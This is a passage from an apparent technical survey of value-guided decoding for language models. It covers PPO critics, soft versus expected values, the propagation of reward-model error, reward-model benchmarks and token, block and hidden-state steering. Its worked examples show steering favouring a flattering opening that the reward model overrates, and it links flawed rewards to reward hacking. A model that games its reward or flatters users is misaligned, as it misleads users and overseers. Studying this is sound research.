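| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

Tripling the data reduced the error by 21% and raised the reward by 0.124, but the two didn't change in proportion. The first 32,000 extra examples reduced the error by 0.041 and raised the reward by 0.068, while the next 32,000 reduced the error by 0.135 and raised the reward by 0.056. One possible explanation is that the error includes mistakes that don't affect steering, such as predictions that are too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt. The error within each prompt would be a better measure. Three dataset sizes are too few to establish a precise relationship, and the reward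 is the reward model's score rather than true quality.

### The critic in PPO

PPO trains its own value function, called the critic. After the model writes a response, PPO compares the response's score with the critic's prediction at each token. The difference is the token's advantage. PPO makes the token more likely if the score was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't throw away your value model!* that developers usually discard the critic after training, and propose using it to steer generation instead.

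The critic's training resembles the direct method, but its target usually includes more than the reward model's score. PPO also charges a penalty for each token that the retrained model makes more likely than the original model did. In the setup that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward for token t is

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The penalties add up to the KL divergence on average, and β sets their strength. Without discounting, the critic's target is the sum of the rewards still to come, so it falls short of the final score by the remaining penalties.

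Liu and colleagues used β = 0.15 to steer the sentiment of 20-token texts. At that setting, doubling a token's probability carries a penalty of 0.10 points. Suppose the retrained model has doubled the probability of every token in a 20-token response that scores 3. The target is 0.92 before the first token and 1.96 halfway through. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the model writes, even if the expected score stays the same.

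Some implementations also rescale the rewards from batch to batch or adjust β during training. Liu and colleagues note that the final β is often lost. Anyone who reuses such a critic may not know how its output relates to the reward model's scores.

Each PPO update also changes the model whose results the critic has to predict, so responses from before the update no longer provide the right targets.

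Developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model, since both networks read text and produce one number. Liu and colleagues did so for their chatbot. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues argue that this can make training fail when responses are long. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, to write long chains of reasoning before answering problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With ordinary PPO, the responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell.

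Yuan and colleagues argue that a reward model learns to score text only at the end marker and tends to give incomplete text lower scores, with the lowest near the start. If the critic's estimate is two points too low at the first token and accurate by the end, the first token can appear up to two points better than it is, whatever the token was. They found that advantages were higher for earlier tokens, and they attribute the shorter responses to this pattern. Rashid and colleagues had argued that a reward model's scores for partial text need not mean anything, but here the scores were also consistently too low.

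Yuan and colleagues propose training the critic before PPO starts. They keep the language model fixed, sample responses from it and train the critic to predict the final reward with λ = 1, which is the direct method. After this pretraining, the responses no longer collapsed in length. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the fast phase as the critic learning the range of the rewards, and the slow phase as it learning which tokens were better. Stopping pretraining early hurt the final result. After 100 steps of PPO, the model solved 20.6% of AIME problems with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the longest pretraining run overfitted.

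They also recommend λ = 1 for the critic throughout PPO. With λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward is close to zero a few hundred tokens before the end, and these responses could run to thousands of tokens. Bootstrapping can still carry information about the reward back to early tokens over many updates, but the language model changes in the meantime, so slow learning is a more serious problem in PPO than with a fixed base model.

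Yuan and colleagues recommend a λ slightly below 1 for the language model's updates, because those updates are more sensitive to noise. With the critic's λ at 1, the model solved 41.3% of the problems when its own λ was 0.95 and 29.4% when it was also 1.

Together, the changes raised accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9% in runs with the same limit on text length. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 49.0% appears to come from runs with twice the limit. The published comparison only partly separates the effects of the two changes. It has no run with separate λs but without pretraining, and the run without separate λs appears to have used λ = 1 for both networks. It therefore shows that the language model benefits from a lower λ, but not how much the critic gains from a higher one.

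In these experiments, a program checked each answer and assigned a reward of 1 or −1, with no KL penalty. The problem with initializing the value function from a reward model should also apply to learned rewards, because it comes from how reward models are trained. The harm should be less lasting when the base model is fixed, because the targets stay the same and further training can correct the initial error. The case for λ = 1 is weaker for short responses, where Han and colleagues got better results with 0.95.

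### Expected value and soft value

The expected value is the average score when the base model finishes the response without steering, but in practice steering usually continues to the end. So a prefix with a low expected value may still be a good choice if some of its continuations are excellent and later steering can reach them.

The standard way to define the best steered model is to maximize the expected score minus a penalty for KL divergence over whole responses, E[r] − β·KL. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to

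$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

To generate from this distribution one token at a time, the base model's probability for each token has to be multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all the base model's continuations after that token. Taking the logarithm of this average and multiplying by β gives the soft value:

$$V_{\text{soft}}(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[\exp(r(x,y_{\le t},z)/\beta)\big]$$

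The probability of a token is then proportional to its base probability times exp(V_soft/β). The soft value is never below the expected value. When β is large, and the penalty therefore strong, the soft value exceeds the expected value by roughly the variance of the scores divided by 2β, so the two are almost equal. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches the highest score the base model can reach.

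Suppose candidate A always leads to a score of 1, while candidate B leads to a score of 3 in 25% of cases and 0 in the rest. A has the higher expected value, 1 compared with 0.75. With β = 1, A's soft value is still 1, but B's is 1.75. After B, the best steered model raises the probability of scoring 3 from 25% to 87%, which gives an average score of 2.61 at a KL divergence of 0.86. Subtracting the divergence from the average score gives the soft value of 1.75. With β = 10, the KL penalty is too large for such a strong shift, and B's soft value falls to 0.84, below A's. If the base model gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, steering by expected value gives A a probability of 56%, while the best steered model gives it only 32%.

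The PPO critic lies between the two. It predicts the score minus the remaining KL penalties for the model as currently trained. If PPO reached the best possible model, the critic's correct prediction would be the soft value.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to dispute earlier claims of optimality. It argues that controlled decoding and Value Augmented Sampling don't generally solve the KL problem because both use the expected value, and it reports simple cases in which the two methods provably fail to maximize reward or stay close to the base model. The example with A and B supports this argument.

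The criticism applies differently to the two earlier papers. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal when steering changes one token and the base model writes the rest. They acknowledge that this problem is more restrictive than the one for whole responses, so their theorem is correct. Han and colleagues claim to solve the problem for whole responses, but their derivation optimizes the choice at one position and ignores how this choice affects the steered model's later prefixes. Their claim therefore holds approximately when the steering is weak, but not in general.

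Learning the soft value by regression is difficult because a few high scores would dominate training, including any that the reward model gave by mistake. With β = 1, the target exp(r/β) is 7.4 for a score of 2 and about 22,000 for a score of 10. Zhou and colleagues instead train the network to predict the distribution of scores. They divide the range of scores into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The loss for one continuation is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the bin containing its score. When every reward is 0 or 1, the network needs only one output, the probability of a 1.

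This method also uses no bootstrapping, so its targets don't depend on the network's own errors. Developers can compute either the expected value or the soft value from the predicted distribution. In the example, if the network predicts a 25% chance of a score of 3 and a 75% chance of a score of 0, candidate B has an expected value of 0.75. Developers can use the same distribution to compute a soft value for any β, so they can change the strength of the KL penalty without retraining the network.

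Q♯ collects data in rounds. In each round, the steered model writes the response up to a random position, the base model finishes it, and the network trains on the results from all rounds so far. The dataset therefore includes the kinds of prefixes that steering produces. Data from earlier rounds stays valid because the base model always writes the ending, whereas PPO's data goes out of date each time its policy is updated.

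Zhou and colleagues report that Q♯ achieved higher accuracy and lower KL divergence than controlled decoding or Value Augmented Sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The comparison doesn't show how much the soft value contributed, because Q♯ also differs from those methods in its loss and its rounds of data collection. In a simpler test, the model had to find a path through a graph with several branches from a central point. Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy, and controlled decoding did about as well.

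For rewards of 0 or 1, as in mathematics, the two values always rank candidates in the same order, since both rise with the probability of success, but they differ in how strongly they favour the better candidate. With β = 0.1, raising the probability of success from 80% to 90% multiplies a token's weight by 2.7 under the expected value but by only 1.1 under the soft value. Raising it from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the weight by 2.7 under the expected value and by 96 under the soft value. The soft value therefore has a strong effect on token choice when the response is likely to fail and very little effect when it is already likely to succeed. This may help explain the lower KL divergence on GSM8K. With a learned reward model, the scores vary continuously and the two values can also rank candidates differently, as they did for A and B.

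## How errors in the reward model pass into the value function

A value function learns to predict the reward model's scores, including the wrong ones. To follow what happens to the mistakes, write the score of a finished response as its true quality q plus an error e:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

True quality is what the reward model should measure, such as the judgement of careful human raters. Averaging both sides over the base model's continuations z of a prefix gives

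$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}_z\big[q(x,y_{\le t},z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[e(x,y_{\le t},z)\big]$$

The mean reward model score over a prefix's continuations equals the value the prefix would have under a perfect reward model plus the reward model's mean error on those continuations. A value function trained on these scores would be wrong by that mean error, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

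*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calls the error e the preference residual. Errors distort steering when their mean differs between competing prefixes, so an error that adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt is harmless.

### Which errors averaging removes

If the reward model scores half of a prefix's continuations one point too high and the other half one point too low, the errors cancel when averaged. The value is then correct even though every score is wrong. A value function can therefore be more reliable than the scores it learned from, as long as the errors are unrelated to the prefix.

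Reward model errors that depend on a feature of the text don't cancel when averaged over continuations, and the value function carries them over to earlier words that make the feature likely. Suppose the reward model gives an extra point to any response that contains a bulleted list, and the base model writes a list in 20% of its responses to some prompt. Before the first token, the mean error is 0.2 points. If the response opens with "Here are some options:", the chance of a list might rise to 90% and the mean error to 0.9. The opening then gains 0.7 points of value without any gain in quality, so steering with the value function will favour it.

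As the response gets longer, the value function averages the reward model's errors over fewer possible endings. At the end marker, the value equals the score, including its whole error. If the errors on the responses to a prompt have a variance of 1, the variance of the mean error across prefixes grows from 0 at the prompt to 1 at the end marker.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by adding noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to the scores that guided ARGS, then measuring the responses with the original scores. The average reward of ordinary ARGS fell from 3.23 to 3.14 on HH-RLHF and rose from 3.26 to 3.31 on SHP. With their threshold method, it fell from 3.33 to 3.31 on HH-RLHF and stayed at 3.40 on SHP. The noise did little harm, probably because it pushed different choices in different directions. But the experiment had no value function, and it doesn't show how well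 either method copes with a consistent bias, because the noise favoured no particular kind of response.

### What more data can correct

The total error of a trained value function V_θ has two parts:

$$V_\theta-\mathbb{E}[q]=\big(V_\theta-V\big)+\mathbb{E}[e]$$

The part in brackets is the network's own fitting error. Sampling noise in the training scores, short training, a network that is too small, and prompts unlike the training prompts all contribute to it. The table separates sampling noise from the other causes because more data affects it differently.

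| Source of error | More continuations per prefix | More prompts | More preference data for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Reduces it | Reduces it where the network generalizes between similar prefixes | No effect |
| Other fitting error | Little effect | Usually reduces it | No effect |
| Mean reward-model error | No effect | No effect | Can reduce it if the new comparisons cover the mistake |

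The usual validation test can't detect the reward model's mean error. Han and colleagues checked their value function against the average scores of new continuations, but the same reward model produced those scores, so a value function that had learned all of the reward model's biases would pass perfectly. Detecting the bias requires a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings of several continuations from each prefix.

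The rule for scoring truncated responses can add a systematic error of its own, which sampling more continuations doesn't remove.

### True quality in the two-prefix example

In the business-plan example, prefix A began a direct answer and prefix B opened by flattering the user. B had a higher mean score (2.0) than A (1.5). Suppose the reward model scores A's continuations correctly but overrates every continuation of B by 1.0 because of the flattery.

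| | Reward-model scores | Mean | True quality | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix A | 2.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prefix B | 2.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 |

Prefix A is really half a point better than the other prefix, but the reward model's scores put it half a point worse. With four continuations per prefix, the standard error of each mean is about 0.2, and sampling error happens to give the right order about 4% of the time. If the means and spread stay the same, 400 continuations per prefix would reduce the standard error to about 0.02 and leave almost no chance of getting the right order.

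If the base model is equally likely to write A or B, steering by expected value with β = 1 chooses B 62% of the time, compared with 38% if the scores were correct.

Whether the order is right depends on the size of the mean error. If the reward model overrated only one in four of B's continuations by a point, the mean error would be 0.25, B's true mean would be 1.75, and the order would be right. It becomes wrong once the mean error exceeds 0.5. The reward model also ranks any two continuations of the same prefix correctly in this example, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up of such pairs.

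### Outliers and the soft value

The soft value, which averages exp(r/β) instead of the scores themselves, is much more sensitive to rare mistakes. Suppose every continuation of a prefix has a true quality of 1, but the reward model wrongly gives 1% of them a score of 10. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, so the mistake adds only 0.09. With β = 1, the soft value is

$$\log\big(0.99\,e^{1}+0.01\,e^{10}\big)=\log(2.7+220.3)\approx 5.4$$

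The flawed prefix's true soft value is 1. If a competing prefix always leads to responses that correctly score 2, it still has a higher expected value than the flawed prefix, but a far lower soft value. After the flawed prefix, the best steered model for these scores would write one of the overrated responses 99% of the time. A stronger KL penalty limits the effect. With β = 10, the flawed prefix's soft value is only 1.14.

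Scores that are too low matter much less than scores that are too high. If the reward model wrongly gave 1% of the continuations a score of −8, the expected value would fall to 0.91 and the soft value only to 0.99.

With the soft value, collecting more continuations can also increase the error. In a sample of ten, there is a 90% chance that none is overrated, and the estimated soft value is then exactly 1, the correct value. A larger sample is more likely to include the outliers and bring the estimate closer to 5.4. Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed up to a thousand samples per prompt to estimate a related quantity, the reward gained by the best steered model, and more when β was small. Zhou and colleagues' method of predicting the whole distribution of scores makes training more stable, but a network that correctly predicts a 1% chance of a score of 10 still gives a soft value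 of 5.4.

Even random errors don't cancel in the soft value. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and are unrelated to true quality, they raise the soft value by s²/(2β). With β = 1, a prefix whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 gains 2 points, while one with a standard deviation of 1 gains half a point. The soft value is therefore biased towards prefixes on which the reward model's errors vary more.

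Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, in general, the best steered model's probability for each response equals that of the best model for true quality multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(e/β), where e is the reward model's error on that response. An error of 9 points gives a factor of about 8,100 when β = 1 and about 20 when β = 3. Their formula for the lost quality contains the same exponential, and they use it to explain why strong optimization of a flawed reward leads to reward hacking. The result describes the exact solution of the KL problem, which steering with a learned value function only approximates.

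Monteiro Paes and colleagues also trace the errors to how developers train reward models. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss captures which response is better but not by how much, so the error can be arbitrarily large even when the loss is as low as possible. This argument is most convincing when each pair has only one label, because the loss then keeps falling as the score of the preferred response rises, and the data don't determine the right gap between the two scores. If many annotators judged each pair and 73% of them chose the same response, the loss would be lowest when that response scored one point higher than the other.

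### How much accuracy the value function loses

Little published evidence separates the network's fitting error from the reward model's error, but the preference test of Mudgal and colleagues allows a rough estimate. In that test, the reward model and both value functions predicted the annotators' choices on the HH-RLHF test pairs and on 1,500 training pairs.

| | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
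| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE (final scores as targets) | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q (bootstrapped targets) | 62.4% | 63.1% |

For a finished response, the correct value is the reward model's score. A perfectly fitted value function would therefore match the reward model's 70.9% accuracy on the test pairs, and the trained value function falls eight points short of this because of fitting error. The other 29.1% of pairs include both the reward model's mistakes and pairs on which people disagree, and the test can't distinguish between them.

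Accuracy falls from 70.9% for the reward model to 63% for the value function. If the value function were equally likely to disagree with the reward model on pairs the reward model got right and on pairs it got wrong, this drop would mean that the two disagreed on about 19% of pairs. The true figure is probably higher, because disagreements should be most common when two responses have similar scores. The reward model is less accurate on such pairs, so disagreeing with it there lowers accuracy less.

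Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. Another likely cause is that they trained the value functions on PaLM 2-XXS's responses to Reddit conversations, while the responses in HH-RLHF came from other models. They call the test a sanity check and consider a good result necessary but not sufficient for a reliable value function.

The reward model's accuracy was 9.5 points lower on the test pairs than on the training pairs, which suggests that it had partly memorized the annotators' choices. The value functions show no comparable drop because they were not trained on those choices. They are trained on the reward model's scores, however, so they still inherit any errors it learned from the choices.

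### The failure with Llama 3

Fitting error can be large enough to make steering useless, which probably explains why controlled decoding failed when Wang and colleagues used Llama3-8B-Instruct as the base model. They tested the value functions on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. When the value functions were trained on scores from the reward model Skywork-Llama, steering lowered the average reward noticeably even at low strength, and steeply as the strength increased. After they scored the same responses with UltraRM-13B and trained again, the results were more stable, but the best setting gained only 0.06 points, which they regard as indistinguishable from noise.

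Doubling the UltraRM dataset to 20,000 scored responses did not improve results, and neither did switching to the network design that had worked with Qwen3-8B or to one from RE-Control.

Wang and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the responses to the training prompts and those to the test prompts. They point out that ARGS, which has no value function that would need to generalize, still worked. With Skywork-Llama and the same base model, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.24 to 1.87 on HH-RLHF and from 1.62 to 2.97 on SHP. The reward model could therefore provide useful guidance, but the learned value function did not capture it.

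This makes fitting error the likely cause, but the more specific explanation is untested. Wang and colleagues don't report how different the two sets of responses were, or how well the value function predicted the scores of new continuations. They also call the failure a fundamental limitation of controlled decoding in this setting, but one base model is limited evidence for that, especially since the same method worked with Qwen3-8B.

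The experiment can't show how much harm the reward model's errors do, because the same reward model, Skywork-Llama, supplied the training scores and measured the results. If the value function had learned all of Skywork-Llama's mistakes, moderate steering should have raised the Skywork-Llama score, whatever happened to true quality. The score fell instead, so the value function was failing to predict the reward model.

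The comparison between the two reward models doesn't isolate the effect of their errors either. Changing the reward model also changes the scale of the scores, how hard they are to predict and the measure of success. A wider range of scores gives the same steering weight a stronger effect, which could explain part of the steep fall under Skywork-Llama. A cleaner experiment would first confirm that each value function predicts its own reward model's scores equally well, and then have people rate the steered responses.

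### How accurate reward models are

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent test of reward models. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and it succeeds if the correct response scores highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them in training.

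The table gives results for the highest-scoring model at the time and for the two Skywork models that Wang and colleagues used. "Focus" tests whether the reward model prefers an on-topic answer, and "ties" uses questions with several correct answers.

| | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (best) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
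| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (Skywork-Qwen) | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama) | 73.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 |

These percentages are lower than those from tests with two responses, but choosing among four is harder. If mistakes on different pairs were independent, a model that ranked 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right response out of four only 73% of the time. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the 70.9% in the HH-RLHF test, because RewardBench 2 mostly uses responses with verifiable faults, while HH-RLHF records preferences on which people can differ.

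The differences between columns matter more for a value function than the average does. Skywork-Llama chose the response that followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, only 42.5% of the time. A value function trained on its scores will often fail to lower the value of a prefix that has already broken such an instruction. The same reward model provides much better targets on safety.

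Older scores need some caution. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of Skywork-Llama later released a version trained without 4,957 pairs that overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench. Wang and colleagues used the earlier version, which was trained with those pairs. *Better Reward Models* also finds that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee less social bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studies ten public reward models based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and traces some of their biases to those base models. Such biases are a plausible source of mean error because they can affect every continuation that expresses a certain value.

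*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still used RewardBench 2 as one of its tests in September 2026. Newer benchmarks cover more specialized judgements. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict individual users' preferences, and the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of computer-use tasks. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%, just below the roughly 90% that the paper describes as a common working standard for training.

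Disagreement between reward models gives another estimate of their error rate, without human labels. Wang and colleagues compared how reward models ranked ten Qwen3 responses per prompt, and found that Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM-13B ordered 40.3% of the pairs differently. If each pair has a correct order, one model is wrong wherever the two disagree, so at least one of them must misorder 20% or more of all pairs. They chose the same best response for only 19.7% of prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. The base model itself generated these responses, so they are the kind a value function would learn from.

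A reward model's benchmark score predicts its success in some uses. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt, the correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. Benchmark scores were much less predictive of results after PPO training. Among 17 reward models, those with scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good language models. But results dropped sharply when the reward model had a different starting point than the language model, even if both descended from the same Llama 3.1 base, or when it was trained on a different mix of prompts. In an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the best models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

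Malik and colleagues didn't test value functions. The best-of-K result is probably the closer comparison, since best-of-K and value function training both apply the reward model to responses from a fixed base model. But a value function is a second network that can fail to learn the reward model's scores, so the correlation for value functions may be lower.

### Accuracy and the spread of scores

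Accuracy measures whether the reward model puts responses in the right order, while an expected value also depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose prefix C always leads to a response with a true quality of 3, and prefix D leads equally often to 2 and to 5. D is better, with a mean of 3.5. A reward model that scores these responses 3, 2 and 3.5 ranks them correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But D's mean score is 2.75, so the value function will rank C higher.

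Best-of-K doesn't have this problem, because it only requires identifying the best response. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-K. They also show that this isn't true for policy gradient methods such as PPO, whose progress also depends on the reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores across responses to the same prompt. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this lower bound.

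To test this, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. Some learned from responses in the UltraFeedback dataset, some from responses by the base model, Pythia-2.8B, and some from a mixture. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance by reducing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores. They put all the models' scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

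| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the base model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the base model's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Perfectly accurate, reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the base model's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to including the deliberately weakened model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026)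 continues this work and sorts reward errors by their effect on policy gradient, classing some as helpful.

The theorem about slow progress doesn't apply to value functions, which learn by regression on fixed scores. If a reward model shrinks all the gaps between its scores by the same factor, the value function can learn the smaller gaps, and a larger steering weight restores their effect. Low variance could still cause trouble if scores differ a lot between prompts but little between responses to the same prompt. The network would then reduce its squared error mainly by learning each prompt's typical score. Its fitting error could obscure the small differences that steering needs, and a larger steering weight would magnify that error too.

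The reward model trained on UltraFeedback was right for 76.2% of that dataset's pairs but only 58.7% of pairs from the base model. The second figure is more relevant to a value function, which would learn from scores on the base model's responses. One likely reason for the gap is that two responses from the same model tend to be more alike. Training on half of each kind of pair raised accuracy on the base model's responses by 5.3 points and lowered it on UltraFeedback by only 0.4 points.

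A wide spread of scores isn't a sign of a good reward model, because errors add to the spread. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B gave the largest variance in scores for every base model they tried. Training on it also produced the largest rise in the reward model's own score, but its low accuracy limited the gain in true quality.

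## How the trained value function steers generation

A trained value function can steer a language model by changing the probability of each possible next token, choosing between short blocks of text, directing edits to the model's hidden state, or guiding a search through possible continuations.

### Reweighting tokens

The most direct method multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token z by a factor that grows with the token's value:

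$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\exp\big(\lambda V_\theta(x,y_{\le t},z)\big)$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the steering and corresponds to 1/β in the KL problem. At λ = 0 the output is the base model's own. As λ grows, the token with the highest value takes nearly all the probability. Generating one token takes four steps:

1. The base model computes a probability for every token.
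2. The value function scores the prefix with each candidate token appended.
3. The decoding program multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(λV).
4. It divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and samples a token.

In the business-plan example, prefix A began a direct answer and prefix B opened with flattery, which the reward model overrated by a point. Suppose the next token determines whether the response follows A or B, the base model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and λ is 2.

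| | Base probability | Learned value | Steered probability | True value | Probability with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct answer) | 60% | 1.5 | 36% | 1.5 | 80% |
| B (flattery) | 40% | 2.0 | 64% | 1.0 | 20% |

The learned values produce weights of 0.6e³ = 12.1 and 0.4e⁴ = 21.8, which give B a probability of 64%. With the true values, B's weight would be only 0.4e² = 3.0. Stronger steering makes the error worse. At λ = 4, B's probability is 83%, whereas the true values would make it 8%.

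Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be far too slow, so Han and colleagues score only the k tokens with the highest probability under the base model and give every other token the average value of those k. Leaving out the average made the results considerably worse. A likely reason is that the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. For example, if each of the k candidates has a value of −4.6 and λ is 1, their weights shrink by a factor of about 100, while without the average the weights of the unscored tokens stay the same. Even if the candidates together had 95% of the probability under the base model, the steered model would then pick an unscored token 84% of the time.

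With this shortcut, token reweighting came close to best-of-128 in summarization while using no more than a sixth of the compute. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of summaries, and their method won 75.0% of comparisons with the unsteered model, 60.1% with a PPO-trained model, and 49.1% with best-of-128. In dialogue, it again did about as well as best-of-128, and it won 55% of comparisons with DPO (direct preference optimization), which retrains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

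The method also works when only some of a model's token probabilities are available. OpenAI's interface gave Han and colleagues the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step of GPT-3.5's generation. They combined these with the value function's predictions and chose the token with the highest combined score. GPT-3.5's success rate with the home-search tool rose from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt contained an example, and from 17.4% to 27.9% when it didn't. Success was also the training reward, so these gains can't come from exploiting a flawed model of human preferences.

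Mudgal and colleagues had less success with token reweighting. On response length, it gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than DPO, but on helpfulness and harmlessness, it hardly improved on retraining methods. The judge was PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model. The two sets of experiments used different base models, value functions and judges, so it's hard to say why the results differ.

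### Selecting blocks of text

Blockwise selection, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced, lets the base model write normally and chooses between the results:

1. Sample K blocks of M tokens from the base model, all continuing the same prefix.
2. Score the prefix plus each block with the value function.
3. Keep the block with the highest value and discard the others.
4. Repeat from the extended prefix until the chosen block contains the end marker.

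Even a small K can steer generation strongly. Suppose every block that opens with A has a learned value of 1.5 and every block that opens with B has 2.0. The procedure keeps B whenever at least one block opens with it. This happens 64% of the time with K = 2, the same as token reweighting at λ = 2, and 95% of the time with K = 6. If the values were correct, K = 6 would select B only when all six blocks opened with it, which happens 0.4% of the time.

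The KL divergence adds up over the blocks. For a response of L tokens, Mudgal and colleagues use the upper bound

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;\Big(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\Big\lceil\frac{L}{M}\Big\rceil$$

averaged over prompts. With K = 6, each block adds at most 0.96, so three blocks add at most 2.9, about the same as the bound for best-of-50.

Their results on response length fit this calculation. Blockwise selection with K = 6 and a CD-Q value function produced about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Best-of-50 needs one response that is good throughout, whereas blockwise selection can keep a good opening and sample new candidates for the next part. Blockwise selection also has a shorter delay, because the user can read the first block as soon as the system chooses it.

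On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection substantially improved the base model's responses, as judged by PaLM 2-L, but fell short of best-of-K. On summaries, it also fell short of best-of-K but beat IPO, a retraining method similar to DPO. The most likely reason for the gap with best-of-K is that best-of-K scores responses with the reward model itself, which predicted annotators' choices better than the value functions did. Length is much easier to predict, so the value function is at less of a disadvantage there.

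Smaller blocks generally gave worse trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues tested blocks of up to 32 tokens, because longer ones would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-K. A longer block gives the value function more text to score, and two blocks of 32 tokens usually differ in more ways than two single tokens. This may also explain why token reweighting helped so little on the same task.

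### Editing the hidden state

RE-Control doesn't score any candidates. Its value function is a small network that reads the base model's last hidden state s, so a program can calculate which change to s would raise the predicted value fastest. For every token, the method starts with an edit u of zero and repeats the update

$$u\leftarrow u+\alpha\,\nabla_s V_\phi(s+u)$$

n times. The base model's output layer then turns s + u into token probabilities. For Vicuna-7B, Kong and colleagues used a step size α of 0.5 and 30 updates. In theory a penalty on the squared size of the edits keeps them small, but in practice the small step size and the limited number of updates do this.

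The edit affects the next token only indirectly. The value function predicts the score that the current prefix will lead to, and it doesn't compare possible next tokens. The edit moves the hidden state towards states that occur after prefixes that lead to higher scores, so the output layer should favour tokens that tend to follow such prefixes, but the sampled token won't necessarily have a high value. An edited state may also be unlike any that real text produces, and large steps made the output incoherent.

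The table gives results for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each method's responses on 300 prompts with the ones that annotators had preferred in the dataset. The method in the third row uses the value function to choose among ten candidate tokens.

| Method | GPT-4 win rate | Average reward | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.6% | 5.894 | 0.60 |
| Prompt asking for helpful, polite answers | 66.0% | 5.913 | 0.69 |
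| Token steering with the value function | 74.6% | 6.105 | 32.13 |
| ARGS | 72.3% | 5.458 | 47.43 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 6.214 | 0.85 |
| RE-Control with the prompt | 80.3% | 6.267 | 0.93 |

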